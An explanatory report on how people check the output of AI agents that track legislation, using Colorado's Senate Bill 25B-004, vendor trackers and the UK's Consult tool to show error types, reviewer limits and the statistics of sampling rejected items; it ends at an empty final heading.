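# Human verification of AI agents that do routine monitoring: error rates, review design and when checking stops working

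## How an AI monitoring pipeline with a human reviewer works

Legislative monitoring, or bill tracking, is the routine work of following what legislatures do and recording it for people whose plans depend on it, such as companies that will have to obey a new law or charities that hope to stop one. People used to do it by hand, with official websites and a spreadsheet. Organisations now give much of the work to an AI agent, a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps and uses tools such as search, a browser or a database. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes how planning, memory and tools make up for a language model's weaknesses, and how some designs leave the final decision to a person.

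A monitoring pipeline repeatedly fetches sources, selects relevant items, records facts about them and publishes the result. In final review, a person checks the agent's output before anyone publishes it or acts on it. Organisations can use such a pipeline to monitor legislatures, regulators or scientific journals. Legislatures are a convenient example because their records are public, so anyone can check a published entry against the official text.

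### The volume of state legislation

The main reason to automate is volume. Quorum's *Bill & Legislative Tracking 101* (2026), a guide from a company that sells tracking software, counts over 130,000 bills introduced in American state legislatures in 2025. MultiState (2024), a firm that tracks bills for clients, counted 246,405 over 2023–24 against 239,365 in 2017–18, a rise of only about 3% in six years. Vendors benefit from high counts, so an official figure is a useful comparison. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Summary of Legislation 2026* (2026) reports that Kansas legislators introduced 629 bills in the 2026 session and carried over 557 from the year before; 157 became law. At the other extreme, van Erven's *2026 State Session Recap Report* (2026), written for the tracking company FiscalNote, counts 9,742 new bills in New Jersey by 17 August and 280 enactments.

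The work also arrives all at once. At the end of January 2026, 38 legislatures were in session, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026).

Someone who follows only AI legislation needs a small fraction of these bills. MultiState's tracker, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, lists 1,208 AI-related bills for 2025, of which 145 became law. Those 1,208 bills are less than 1% of Quorum's total, though the two vendors' counts are only roughly comparable. For 2026, *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a policy group for startups, reports more than 1,500 AI-related bills in 45 states. Reading 130,000 titles at ten seconds each would take one person about 360 hours, or nine full working weeks, and would not reveal any amendments.

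### One bill, step by step

Four kinds of error can occur. An omission is a relevant bill that the pipeline fails to report, and a false alarm is an irrelevant one that it reports. A field error is a wrong fact in the record of a correctly selected bill. An outdated record was right when the agent wrote it but is wrong now.

Colorado's Senate Bill 25B-004 is a good bill to follow because several public trackers got parts of it wrong. In 2024 Colorado enacted Senate Bill 24-205, a law against discrimination by high-risk AI systems, with duties due to start on 1 February 2026. On 21 August 2025, in a special session, Senator Rodriguez and Representatives Titone and Bacon introduced 25B-004 to repeal those provisions and replace them with a different scheme (Colorado General Assembly, *Concerning Measures Effective No Later Than June 30, 2026, to Increase Transparency*). Legislators amended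 the bill within days. The final act (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 25B-004*) keeps the 2024 law and does little except change 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026 throughout. The governor signed it on 28 August.

Fetching comes first. A program asks each legislature's website or data service what is new. Some legislatures make this easy: through the New York State Senate's *Bills and Resolutions API*, a tracker can request every bill whose status, sponsor or full text changed between two moments, and it receives a structured record with each amended version inside. Elsewhere the pipeline needs a scraper, a program that copies data out of web pages made for human readers. Open States' *Open Legislative Data Report Card Methodology* (2024), a set of ratings from a project that collects legislative data, has Colorado at the top mark for timeliness but below average for machine readability,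 the mark for sites that keep data in PDFs or behind awkward scripts. (Massachusetts, which published the ratings, did not audit them.)

Monitoring programs also differ in how often they check for updates. Plural, the company that took over Open States, scrapes every source at least daily and some hourly. BillTrack50 refreshes the status of known bills within an hour or so but adds new matching bills only overnight, according to its *Data Update Frequency*. A bill can change before then. A Senate committee adopted four amendments to 25B-004 on the day it was introduced.

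If a source is down or posts late, the pipeline omits an item or keeps an outdated record. The final reviewer is unlikely to notice either error. Nothing in the review queue shows that the pipeline never fetched a bill, and an outdated record looks current unless it includes the time of the last successful fetch.

Next, the pipeline filters the bills. A keyword filter keeps those that contain chosen words, while a meaning-based search compares each bill's text with a plain-language description of the topic. The official title of 25B-004 contains the phrase "to increase transparency for algorithmic systems" but not "artificial intelligence", so a filter that looked for "artificial intelligence" in titles would drop the bill. The same filter on the full text would keep it, since "artificial intelligence" appears in every substantive section. Meaning-based search would probably catch "algorithmic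 systems", but it produces a relevance score, and someone has to set the cutoff. LegiScan, which supplies bill data to other trackers, offers full-text searches with relevance cutoffs of this sort. A relevant bill that scores below the cutoff becomes an omission, and again the reviewer does not see it.

The agent then judges which of the remaining bills are relevant. It can make false alarms and omissions, but what counts as either depends on how the organisation defines relevance. MultiState counts a bill as AI-related if it concerns autonomous vehicles, facial recognition or a budget item for AI education, among many other things. For a lender that only wants to know its duties when it uses AI to assess borrowers, the budget item is a false alarm. Even specialists count the same year's laws differently. MultiState lists 145 AI laws for 2025, while Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation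 Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) lists 159, with data centre laws counted separately. These counts may both be correct under their own definitions, but an organisation must write down its definition before anyone can say how many bills its pipeline missed. False alarms are the easiest errors for a reviewer to catch because the irrelevant bills appear on the screen. Usually nobody checks the bills that the agent rejected, so any relevant ones among them go unnoticed.

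The agent fills in fields such as sponsor, status and dates for each bill it keeps. Colorado's bills show new wording in capitals and strike through the wording it replaces. When software converts the PDF to plain text, the strike-through can disappear, leaving text such as "On and after February 1, 2026 JUNE 30, 2026". If the agent takes the first date, it records the date from the old law instead of the new one.

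Bill-tracking services can use the same status term differently. In the glossary of the tracking service State Affairs, "passed" can mean approval by one chamber or by both, depending on context. BillTrack50 uses the word only for a bill that both chambers have passed in identical form. A pipeline that merged data from the two services without reconciling their definitions could report that a bill had passed both chambers when one had yet to vote.

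Public trackers also contain date errors. Plural's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) gives the introduction date of 25B-004 as 25 August at the top of the page and 21 August in the list of actions. BillTrack50's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) lists the bill as passing on 28 August, although the Senate cast the last vote on the 26th. The later date may be when the tracker registered the change. The "effective date" could defensibly be either 25 November 2025, when the act took effect, or 30 June 2026, when the duties it postponed were to begin. A reviewer can find an error in one of these fields only by opening the official source, because a date such as "28 August" does not look wrong on its own.

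Summarising is harder to check. The AI summary on Colorado Capitol Watch's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) describes a bill that repeals the 2024 protections and replaces them with a new framework, which was true of the introduced version. The status field beside it correctly shows that the governor signed the bill, but the page still lists Titone, whose name is not on the final act, as a sponsor. The page also links to a fiscal note from September 2025, so the site kept updating some fields after the signing, but not the summary or sponsors.

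BillTrack50's AI summary makes a different mistake. It uses the amended text, with the June date, but describes the duties in it as "new requirements". In August 2025, those duties had already been on the statute book since 2024. An amending act reprints the sections it changes, so a reader who ignores the typography that marks the changes will mistake all of it for new law.

Both summaries would be hard for a final reviewer to check. The bill kept its title through every amendment, so the outdated summary on Colorado Capitol Watch fits the title better than a correct one would. A reviewer who checked BillTrack50's summary against the act would find every duty it lists. The mistake is the word "new", and to catch it the reviewer has to know the 2024 law or what the capital letters mean. The official summary is not a reliable guide either, because the one on the introduced bill carries a warning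 that it does not reflect later amendments.

At the approval step, the reviewer accepts, corrects or rejects the record. Reviewers can also introduce errors here, by rejecting a relevant bill or changing a correct date. Even without software, people mix up versions of a bill. For example, the news outlet Government Technology correctly reported the delay to June 2026 but called the signed law the "AI Sunshine Act", a name that appears in the introduced text but not in the final act.

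Publication adds delay. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Fryc, 2026) updates its entries on Thursdays, which is often enough for most bills. Bill 25B-004 appeared on a Thursday, and the governor had signed it by the next. A weekly tracker could have recorded the proposal accurately in one edition and had to rewrite the entry almost completely in the following one.

The remaining step is updating the published information when a bill changes. FastDemocracy's *Concerning measures effective no later than June 30, 2026, to increase transparency* (2025) lists ten versions of the text and sixteen amendments, fourteen of them adopted, all within eight days. If every change goes back to the reviewer, they have to check the same bill repeatedly. If changes go straight to publication, the original approval covers text that the reviewer never saw. In Congress, a substitute amendment can replace everything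 after the enacting clause with an entirely different text, according to GovInfo, the federal government's document service.

A record can go out of date even when nothing happens to its bill. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed another act, 13 days after its introduction (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It repealed the 2024 provisions and replaced them with duties that start on 1 January 2027, so the 2024 law will never take effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) points out. Any record of 25B-004 that still gives 30 June 2026 as the start of AI duties in Colorado is now misleading. A pipeline that watches only that bill would find no change and would not prompt the reviewer to look again, because the bill's last action is still its signature in August 2025.

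### Four measures

Suppose legislators introduce 1,000 bills in a month and 50 are relevant under the organisation's written definition. The agent reports 60 bills, of which 45 are relevant and 15 are false alarms, and misses the other 5 relevant bills. The agent's records for 10 of the 45 relevant bills contain a field error. So the reviewer receives 60 items, 25 of them wrong in some way. The reviewer rejects 12 false alarms, corrects 8 records and accepts the remaining 40 unchanged.

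| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of all relevant items that the pipeline reports | 45 of 50, or 90% |
| Precision | Share of reported items that are relevant | 45 of 60, or 75% |
| Detection rate | Share of the errors put before the reviewer that the reviewer catches | 20 of 25, or 80% |
| Approval rate | Share of items that the reviewer accepts unchanged | 40 of 60, or 67% |

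The five omissions do not count towards the detection rate, because the reviewer never saw them. A reviewer who judged all 60 items correctly would have a detection rate of 100%, but recall would still be 90%.

Approval rate is the easiest of these numbers to collect, because the review software can log it automatically, but it is also the easiest to misread. The reviewer here approved 40 of the 60 items, though only 35 deserved approval. A 100% approval rate could come from someone who clicked "approve" on everything or from a careful reviewer of a flawless agent. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to know which items were wrong. Measuring recall takes even more work, because somebody has to search the 940 bills that the agent did not report.

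### Where the human check can sit

Final review is one of three roles a person can have in the pipeline. Another is approving the agent's actions as it works. The agent pauses before a step such as opening a paid database or overwriting an existing record, and a person allows or refuses it. This can stop a harmful action before it happens, and it can expose an error that is hard to see later. For example, BillTrack50 links to several versions of 25B-004 whose file names differ only in their last few characters. A person who saw which file the agent was about to summarise could notice that it was the introduced version. But the person approving that step has not seen the finished record, so they cannot vouch for it.

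The third position is an audit after publication, in which a person compares a sample of records with their sources. An audit comes too late for readers who have already relied on a wrong entry, and it corrects only the records in the sample. FiscalNote's session report shows that partial checking can miss errors, although its checks came during writing. Staff spot-checked figures against live data, but the published text still gives the share of bills Montana enacted as 48.9% in one place and 51.3% in another. An audit can estimate the error rate across everything the pipeline publishes. If the auditor also samples the bills that the agent fetched and discarded, the audit can estimate how many relevant ones the agent rejected. To find bills that the pipeline never fetched, the auditor has to start from the legislature's own list.

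## How legislative trackers divide the work between AI and people

When a legislative tracker advertises human review, the reviewer may be an analyst who reads each bill or a customer who clicks "confirm" on a suggestion. Vendors are the main source on these arrangements, and they disclose who makes the final decision much more readily than how often that person is right.

### Commercial trackers

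Quorum (2025) launched AI tracking of state bills in August 2025. The software ranked bills by relevance, searched by meaning, wrote summaries for each client and showed reviewed and unreviewed bills on one screen. Quorum promised in its headline to eliminate manual review, but the review screen suggests that people were still reviewing bills. The ranking changed the order in which they worked, which matters when many bills arrive at once. Quorum gives the example of a day with more than 300. A team that reads from the top and runs out of time before reaching the 280th bill will miss it, even if it is relevant.

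Eleven months later, Quorum was marketing human control over its AI. *Introducing the Bill Tracker Agent* (2026) describes an agent that matches each new bill to one of the client's issues, such as energy or tax, then suggests a stance, a priority and a summary, and gives its reasons in plain language. Nothing enters the client's record until a member of staff confirms it.

The company's example is a Tuesday in March with 60 new bills. The agent has filled in suggestions for 52 of them, and staff review the ones that match the organisation's standard "in seconds". At ten seconds each, all 52 would take under nine minutes. In ten seconds, a reviewer can notice that the agent suggests supporting a bill the organisation obviously opposes, but can't open the bill and discover that the summary describes a superseded version, as happened with Colorado's 25B-004. The agent's reasons may help, but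 a reviewer who reads only those has no independent source to check them against.

Each confirmation also shapes later suggestions. Quorum (2026) claims in its press release that the suggestions improve as reviewers confirm positions. Suppose the agent wrongly marks a bill on data centre taxes as low priority, and a hurried reviewer confirms it. When a similar bill arrives from another state, the agent can treat that approval as the organisation's judgement. The next reviewer then sees a suggestion that matches the earlier decision, which makes the mistake harder to spot. Staff can inspect and edit what the agent has learned, so a careful team could find the error. But Quorum does not explain whether an unedited confirmation counts for as much as a correction, which affects how much harm careless confirmations do.

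The company argues that the design makes sorting more consistent. Five people who sort the same bills will each apply a slightly different idea of "high priority", and the reasoning behind the old tags is lost when the senior analyst leaves. A shared standard should help with both problems, but it will also repeat any error it contains across every similar bill.

MultiState leaves more of the reading to people. According to its *Track Artificial Intelligence legislation in real time*, MultiState's analysts review and categorise every piece of legislation and write a summary of every version of every bill, alongside a language model that draws on their expertise. For 25B-004, that would mean ten summaries. An analyst who wrote the last one from the final text would be unlikely to describe the introduced bill by mistake. MultiState does not explain whether its analysts write from scratch or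 edit the model's drafts, and an analyst who edits a plausible draft has less reason to go back to the bill.

OmniLegislation (2026), a service launched in August 2026 from $149 a month, sends results to customers without human review. An AI agent interviews each new subscriber for about five minutes and sets up the monitoring. The software compares new documents with the subscriber's interests by meaning, and an AI "relevance judge" decides which candidates go into a daily digest. Founder Scott McIntosh presents the absence of manual tracking as a selling point. For one client, a healthcare staffing company, the service evaluated 5,000 documents and delivered 39. Those may have been the right 39, but if the judge wrongly rejected 1% of the other 4,961, the client missed about 50 relevant documents, more than it received.

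### Leads for reporters and questions for students

CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, treats its AI's conclusions as unpublished notes. Its Digital Democracy database lets the public search bills, votes, campaign donations and transcripts of public hearings. Students verify the AI transcription and match each statement to its speaker, a task the AI could not do when the project started.

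The AI also writes tip sheets, which only journalists see, flagging anomalies such as unusual votes and possible conflicts of interest. "They are notes. They are not facts," the newsroom's chief executive, Neil Chase, says in JournalismAI's *CalMatters*. Reporters discuss the tips with editors and use them as potential leads. In National Press Foundation's *How CalMatters Uses AI to Keep Officials Accountable in State Politics* (2026), the reporter Ryan Sabalow says California legislators sometimes kill a bill quietly by abstaining. A voting record shows that a legislator did not vote, but a reporter has to find out why.

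Quorum users can accept a suggestion with one click, whereas CalMatters reporters have to spend working time on a tip, so a false one is more likely to be dropped than published. This works because a newsroom does not need to follow every lead. A company that has to obey every new law cannot leave alerts unpursued in the same way, since a bill it ignored could still bind it. CalMatters' design also does not catch stories that the AI fails to flag.

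Brown University's AISLE project relies even more on people. Its 22 trained student evaluators use a set of 159 questions to assess each AI bill. By March 2026 they had evaluated about 100 bills, roughly a twentieth of the number of AI-related bills (1,804) that a search by the same Brown centre had found by April 2025. Someone has to choose which bills to evaluate, and any mistake in that choice happens before the careful reading starts.

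### What the filters remove first

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of how Brown's Center for Tech Responsibility and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found those 1,804 state and federal bills. They searched Open States data for about 50 keywords, from "facial recog" to "frontier model". A bill that contained "artificial intelligence" or "automated decision" qualified automatically. Any other bill needed at least four keyword matches or a high density of them, about one per hundred words if the formula uses base-10 logarithms. This threshold removed an Arizona bill on pornography that mentions facial recognition once.

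The team left the bare abbreviation "AI" off the list because "ai" is a word in Hawaiian and "AI/AN" stands for "American Indian and Alaska Native". This avoids many false alarms, but it could also exclude a short bill that uses only the abbreviation and none of the longer phrases on the list, such as "AI task force".

The team then removed about 89 bills with "fiscal", "budget" or "appropriation" in the title, because budget bills cover so many subjects. MultiState includes some budget items. The team also removed Puerto Rico's bills, because its software could not handle Spanish. More than 20 of those bills concern AI, including one that would create a government AI officer. Both exclusions are reasonable for a report on broad trends in legislation, and the team calls for other researchers to cover more languages. But an employer in San Juan who used the same filter to monitor new duties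 would miss every relevant Puerto Rican bill.

The search also missed Utah's Senate Bill 131. The researchers knew from their own work that it was an AI bill, so they added "Information Technology Act" to the keywords to include it, and they reported this in an endnote. The fix depended on their already knowing about the bill, so it doesn't show how many unfamiliar bills the search missed.

The false alarms are much easier to see. The appendix lists example bills for each topic, and one education example is a Texas resolution congratulating a high school team on winning an agricultural issues contest. All five examples under one health topic are Virginia bills about hospitals and nursing facilities, covering matters such as clergy visits and emergency-room staffing. None of their titles mentions AI. The bills probably amend, and so reprint, a section of Virginia law that already contains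 one of the keywords. A reviewer who skimmed the titles would question these bills at once.

Even a bill that passes every filter may be shortened before the next step. Pham and colleagues cut 245 bills of more than 5,000 words down to the passages around the keywords, which left an average of 23% of the text. If an AI agent summarised one of these extracts, it could miss an exemption or a start date elsewhere in the bill, and a reviewer who saw only the extract would miss it too.

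### The University of Denver's validation

The Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data (CAID) at the University of Denver runs a free tracker that scans state bills for about 128 keyword patterns. CAID checks the tracker's coverage against a list of AI legislation from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), an association of the legislatures. CAID's *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States* counts 3,502 bills that NCSL confirms and reports that the tracker's pipeline captures "all bills that appear in both sources".

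This test could not have failed, because a bill appears in both sources only if the pipeline has already captured it. Suppose NCSL listed 100 bills and the keywords found only 60 of them. The overlap would be those 60 bills, so the result would still be 100%. According to CAID's *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, the centre looks up only flagged bills in the NCSL list, so the 40 missing bills would never enter the comparison. To measure recall against NCSL, the centre would have to start from NCSL's list and count how many of those bills the keywords had found. It already has both datasets, so this would take little work, although estimating how many bills both lists missed would take further calculation.

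The centre's methods page puts the NCSL list at about 2,600 distinct bills, but the launch report has 3,502 confirmed matches. The two pages may date from different stages of the project, or the centre may match bills by state and number without checking the session. Legislatures reuse bill numbers from one session to the next, so one NCSL entry could then confirm several unrelated bills. The launch report also calls the 3,502 matches "laws", which cannot be right if the word means enacted bills, since MultiState counted only 145 AI laws in 2025.

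The centre did one check that could find errors when it tested its keywords on about 650 bills that people had classified by hand. It removed 36 patterns that were too general, including "data", "bias" and "temperature", which should have reduced false alarms. CAID publishes neither precision nor recall from the test, so a user cannot tell how far false alarms fell or whether removing the patterns also excluded relevant bills.

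### What the experts checked in Consult

Detailed figures on people checking AI output are available for Consult, a tool that the British government's Incubator for AI built to sort replies to public consultations. A language model proposes themes for each question, officials edit and approve the list, and the model assigns themes to every reply. As in bill tracking, the software labels more text than staff can comfortably read. However, themes are more a matter of opinion than a bill's status or date, so a disagreement between Consult and a reviewer does not always mean that one of them is wrong.

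In the first live evaluation of Consult, on cosmetic procedures in Scotland, officials checked every response. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe et al., 2025) reports that six reviewers shared the work and took a median of 23 seconds per response. They saw each response beside tick-boxes that Consult had already filled in, and left its selections unchanged for 60% of responses. Consult's agreement with the reviewers averaged an F1 score of 0.76. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If a reviewer assigns two themes to a response and Consult finds only one of them, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

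The reviewers did more than click through. They added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, and they spent longer on longer replies. The replies they reviewed in under five seconds averaged about 12 words, and they made almost no changes to those.

The reviewers were most useful for spotting themes missing from the list. Consult labelled a reply "Other", meaning that no listed theme fitted, only 47 times, while the reviewers did so 793 times. Sometimes the reviewer had overlooked an existing theme, and sometimes the reply was negative but had no obvious category. Other replies raised new themes. When reviewers went back to these, they often found that a longer list Consult had produced at the start already covered them, but the themes were lost when the list was condensed and edited.

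The Scottish reviewers wanted to stop checking every response, but they did not trust the output without any human checks. In May 2025 the UK government announced that Consult would soon run on major consultations without officials reviewing each response. Officials would still look at the themes and the sorted responses through a dashboard. A dashboard makes the listed themes easy to browse, but someone who looks only at that list will struggle to notice a missing theme.

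The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales, then used Consult on a much larger scale. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours, for £240, and experts took 22 hours to check the results. That averages about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts cannot have read them all.

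The evaluation compared the tool's output with that of human reviewers on a sample of responses (Independent Water Commission, 2025). Neither the Commission nor the government's announcement gives the sample size. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds per response, reviewers could complete about 3,400 readings in 22 hours. Two groups of experts took part, so if both read the same responses, the sample may have been nearer 1,700.

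Of the remaining material, policy experts individually analysed the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups. About 88% of the 50,114 responses came through two campaign surveys, and the Commission dealt separately with another 4,100 or so campaign replies that did not follow its questionnaire. Dividing the work this way seems a sensible use of scarce time, but "22 hours to check the results" is a misleading description of it.

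The check covered only a sample of the replies, so any errors in the others stayed in the results. That may be acceptable when the aim is to rank themes, since scattered errors rarely change which theme comes first. In Scotland the reviewers' corrections moved themes by an average of only 0.4 to 1.25 places, depending on the question. Errors in bill tracking do not average out like this, because a company that relies on a record with the wrong start date is misled however accurate the other records are.

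The UK government also reported that Consult agreed with one or both of the expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favors Consult, because it had two chances to match and each human group had one. If agreement means identical themes, a third human group that was no better than the other two, and agreed with each of them 55% of the time, could match at least one of them up to 77.5% of the time. Consult's 83% is still higher. Under the same assumption, its average agreement with a single group was between about 60% and 69%, so its lead over the human groups was between 5 and 14 percentage points, not 28.

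In a larger evaluation, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses for the Department for Work and Pensions, at a median of 19 seconds each. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses. When two people reviewed the same response, their final answers were identical 65% of the time. The evaluators concluded that Consult was closer to the reviewers than the reviewers were to each other, although the reviewers had seen Consult's themes before giving their answers.

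But both reviewers started from Consult's answer. Suppose it assigns themes A and B to a reply. One reviewer adds C and another removes B. Each reviewer's answer now differs from Consult's by one theme and from the other reviewer's by two. Consult's answer is closer to both because it was the starting point, whether or not it was good. The two percentages also come from different phases, and experts gave more feedback on the themes between those phases.

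Consult did less well in an earlier test against a separate standard. *Consult*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes how a senior adviser set the correct themes for a set of old consultation replies. The AI matched those themes 62% of the time, against 70% to 73% for two human labellers. The labellers also made procedural errors, such as skipping a reply, on 29 of 1,200 responses. The test used an earlier version of the tool, so it does not disprove the later results, but it does suggest that the way reviewers work affects the score. The Department for Transport tested its own consultation tool against analyses by people using a blind design, which avoids the problem of a shared starting point.

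As of September 2026, the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* described Consult as being tested on a small number of live consultations, with wider use planned for 2027.

### Which figures are public

In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies the British Parliament, says that people still have to check the themes and that officials should declare when and how they use AI. Several of the organisations here explain how they use AI, but figures on how well it works are scarcer.

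| Organisation or tool | Who checks | Figures available |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum | Client's staff confirm each suggestion | An illustrative day; no error or approval rate |
| MultiState | Analysts review every bill | No error rate |
| OmniLegislation | The subscriber reads the digest | 39 delivered from 5,000; no precision or recall |
| CalMatters | Students check transcripts; reporters follow up tips | No error rate for transcripts or tips |
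| CAID | People classified about 650 bills to test keywords | A coverage claim that cannot reveal omissions |
| Pham and colleagues | Researchers set the filters | Full keyword list and one known omission; no precision or recall |
| Consult | Officials check all responses or a sample | Approval rates, review times and agreement scores |

None of them reports how often people catch the AI's mistakes, even though most of these arrangements depend on it. Consult's evaluators came closest, but they scored the tool by treating the reviewers' answers as correct, so a mistake that Consult made and a reviewer accepted counts as correct for both. Researchers have published error rates for AI legal research tools, so this kind of measurement is feasible.

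## What calculation shows about the limits of a final check

Some limits of final review follow from arithmetic, whatever the real error rates of the agent and the reviewer are. In an invented example with round numbers, an agent screens 10,000 bills, 200 of which are relevant. Its recall is 90%, so it reports 180 of the relevant bills and misses 20. Its precision is 80%, so it reports 225 bills in total, including 45 false alarms.

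### What the reviewer leaves behind

A reviewer who catches 80% of the false alarms removes 36 and leaves 9. All 20 omissions remain, because none of them was on the list. As a formula:

errors left = omissions + false alarms × (1 − detection rate) = 20 + 45 × 0.2 = 29

The review raised precision from 80% to 95% (180 of 189 published bills) but left recall at 90%. It removed 36 of the original 65 errors, or 55%. A flawless reviewer would have removed 45, or 69%, so better training or more concentration could remove at most nine more errors.

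Field errors work the same way, but they need their own detection rate, which may be much lower than the rate for false alarms.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer never rejects a relevant bill. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the 180, nine more bills are missed, recall drops to 85.5% and the total rises to 38 errors. A reviewer who wrongly rejected one relevant bill in five would create 36 omissions while removing 36 false alarms, which would leave most organisations worse off.

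### Time and cost

Checking the 225 items at five minutes each takes 18.75 hours. If they all have to go out the same day and the reviewer has six hours for them, each item gets 1.6 minutes.

If the reviewer still spends five minutes on each item, six hours is enough for 72 items, and the other 153 go through unread. The overall detection rate is then 72/225 × 80%, or about 26%, and about 33 of the 45 false alarms reach publication. If the reviewer instead gives every item 1.6 minutes, detection presumably falls too, but only an experiment can show by how much.

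The cost of catching one error depends on how many of the items are wrong as well as on how good the reviewer is:

minutes per error caught = minutes per item ÷ (error share × detection rate)

In the invented case, catching one false alarm takes 5 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8), or about 31 minutes. At $60 an hour, that costs about $31.

| Share of items that are wrong | Cost per error caught, 80% detection | Cost per error caught, 40% detection |
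|---|---|---|
| 20% | $31 | $63 |
| 5% | $125 | $250 |
| 1% | $625 | $1,250 |

So a better agent makes each error more expensive to catch, even if the reviewer is as sharp as before. The reviewer may also become less accurate, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). If an organisation's agent improves from 20% errors to 1% and its reviewer catches a smaller share of them, the cost per caught error in the table could rise from $31 to something nearer $1,250. The organisation would still be better off overall, with far fewer errors to catch, but the case for having a person read every item would be much weaker.

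### Sampling the rejected bills

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that even a very careful review of the 225 reported bills cannot reveal anything about the other 9,775. If 180 of the reported bills are relevant, someone who studies only those 225 sees the same evidence whether none of the rejected bills are relevant or all of them are. The only answer that is safe in both cases is "up to 9,775 omissions". Nobody would believe that every rejected bill is relevant, but the review itself provides no evidence against it.

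Somebody therefore has to read rejected bills. Lawyers have done the equivalent for years, because they use software to decide which documents to hand over in a lawsuit and must then show that it did not miss too many. They usually use the elusion test, in which a person reads a random sample of the documents that the process set aside. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in this work, explains that sampling the whole collection becomes burdensome when relevant documents are rare. In the invented case, a sample of 300 from all 10,000 bills would include only about six relevant ones, too few for a useful estimate of recall.

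Suppose an auditor reads 300 of the 9,775 rejected bills and finds none that are relevant. By a standard approximation, the rule of three, the highest plausible rate of relevant bills among those rejected is 3 divided by the sample size, with 95% confidence. Here that is 1%, or about 98 missed bills. With 180 relevant bills found, recall could be as low as 65%.

The table uses the exact calculation that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari set out for sampling without replacement, which lowers the 98 to 95. The last column gives the chance of finding nothing when 20 relevant bills are missing, as in this case.

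| Rejected bills read, none relevant | Omissions still possible | Recall could be as low as | Chance of finding none if 20 are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 191 | 49% | 73% |
| 300 | 95 | 65% | 54% |
| 600 | 47 | 79% | 28% |
| 1,300 | 20 | 90% | 6% |

A sample of 300 will contain none of the 20 missing bills slightly more than half the time. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that small samples can give a misleading impression of perfect recall in this way. In the bottom row, a sample large enough to demonstrate 90% recall will almost always include at least one of the missing bills, and the bound then falls below 90%. So when a pipeline's recall really is 90%, this method can hardly ever demonstrate it, even though reading 1,300 bills at five minutes each would take 108 hours.

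A cleverer sampling scheme can't avoid most of this work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum amount of reading for any audit that must be reliable wherever the omissions are, even if the auditor chooses each bill based on what earlier ones showed. To rule out 21 or more omissions here, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, an auditor would have to read at least about 420 rejected bills on average when no rejected bill is relevant.

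Stated margins of error can make such samples seem more precise than they are. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* argues that vendors and commentators grossly exaggerate how precisely sampling can estimate recall.

The usual sample size for "95% confidence with a 5% margin of error" is 385 items. Five per cent of 9,775 rejected bills is 489, more than twice the number of relevant bills in the case. The uncertainty is smaller if the auditor finds no relevant bills in the sample, but the rejected bills could still include about 75 relevant ones.

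The auditor can also make mistakes. An auditor who knows that the agent rejected every bill in the pile will expect to find nothing, and *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that nobody can put a limit on the resulting error. Mixing rejected and reported bills and hiding the agent's verdicts removes that cue, but even then the auditor can overlook relevant bills. If the auditor recognises only 80% of them, the possible omissions rise from 95 to about 120.

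The elusion test also misses reviewers' mistakes, because it samples only the documents that nobody read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates this with five million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and the software sets aside the other four million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 are relevant, which puts recall at 76%. But samples of the documents that people did read suggest that the reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000 relevant ones and wrongly accepted 25,000 irrelevant ones, which lowers recall to 37%.

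Real cases show similar gaps. According to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*, lawyers at the firm Redgrave compared review methods on 45,004 documents from a public archive on opioids, including one in which a team of 24 reviewers worked through a single software-ranked queue. ACEDS reports that this workflow's recall was 100% when estimated from the elusion sample, which is drawn from the documents the software discarded, but 64% when an expert judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier decisions. The software's discards did seem to contain no relevant documents, but reviewers had rejected relevant documents in the queue.

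In bill tracking, this gap takes little time to close. The reviewer in the hypothetical case rejects 36 false alarms and perhaps nine relevant bills, so a colleague could reread all 45 in under four hours.

Losses at each stage compound. If the pipeline fetches 95% of relevant bills, the keyword filter keeps 90% of those and the agent reports 90% of what is left, overall recall is 77%. A sample of the agent's rejects measures only the last of these rates. If the team uses the omissions it finds to improve its keywords, as Pham and colleagues did with the Utah bill, it needs a fresh sample to test the new version, because the old one can no longer give an unbiased result.

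### Comparing two trackers

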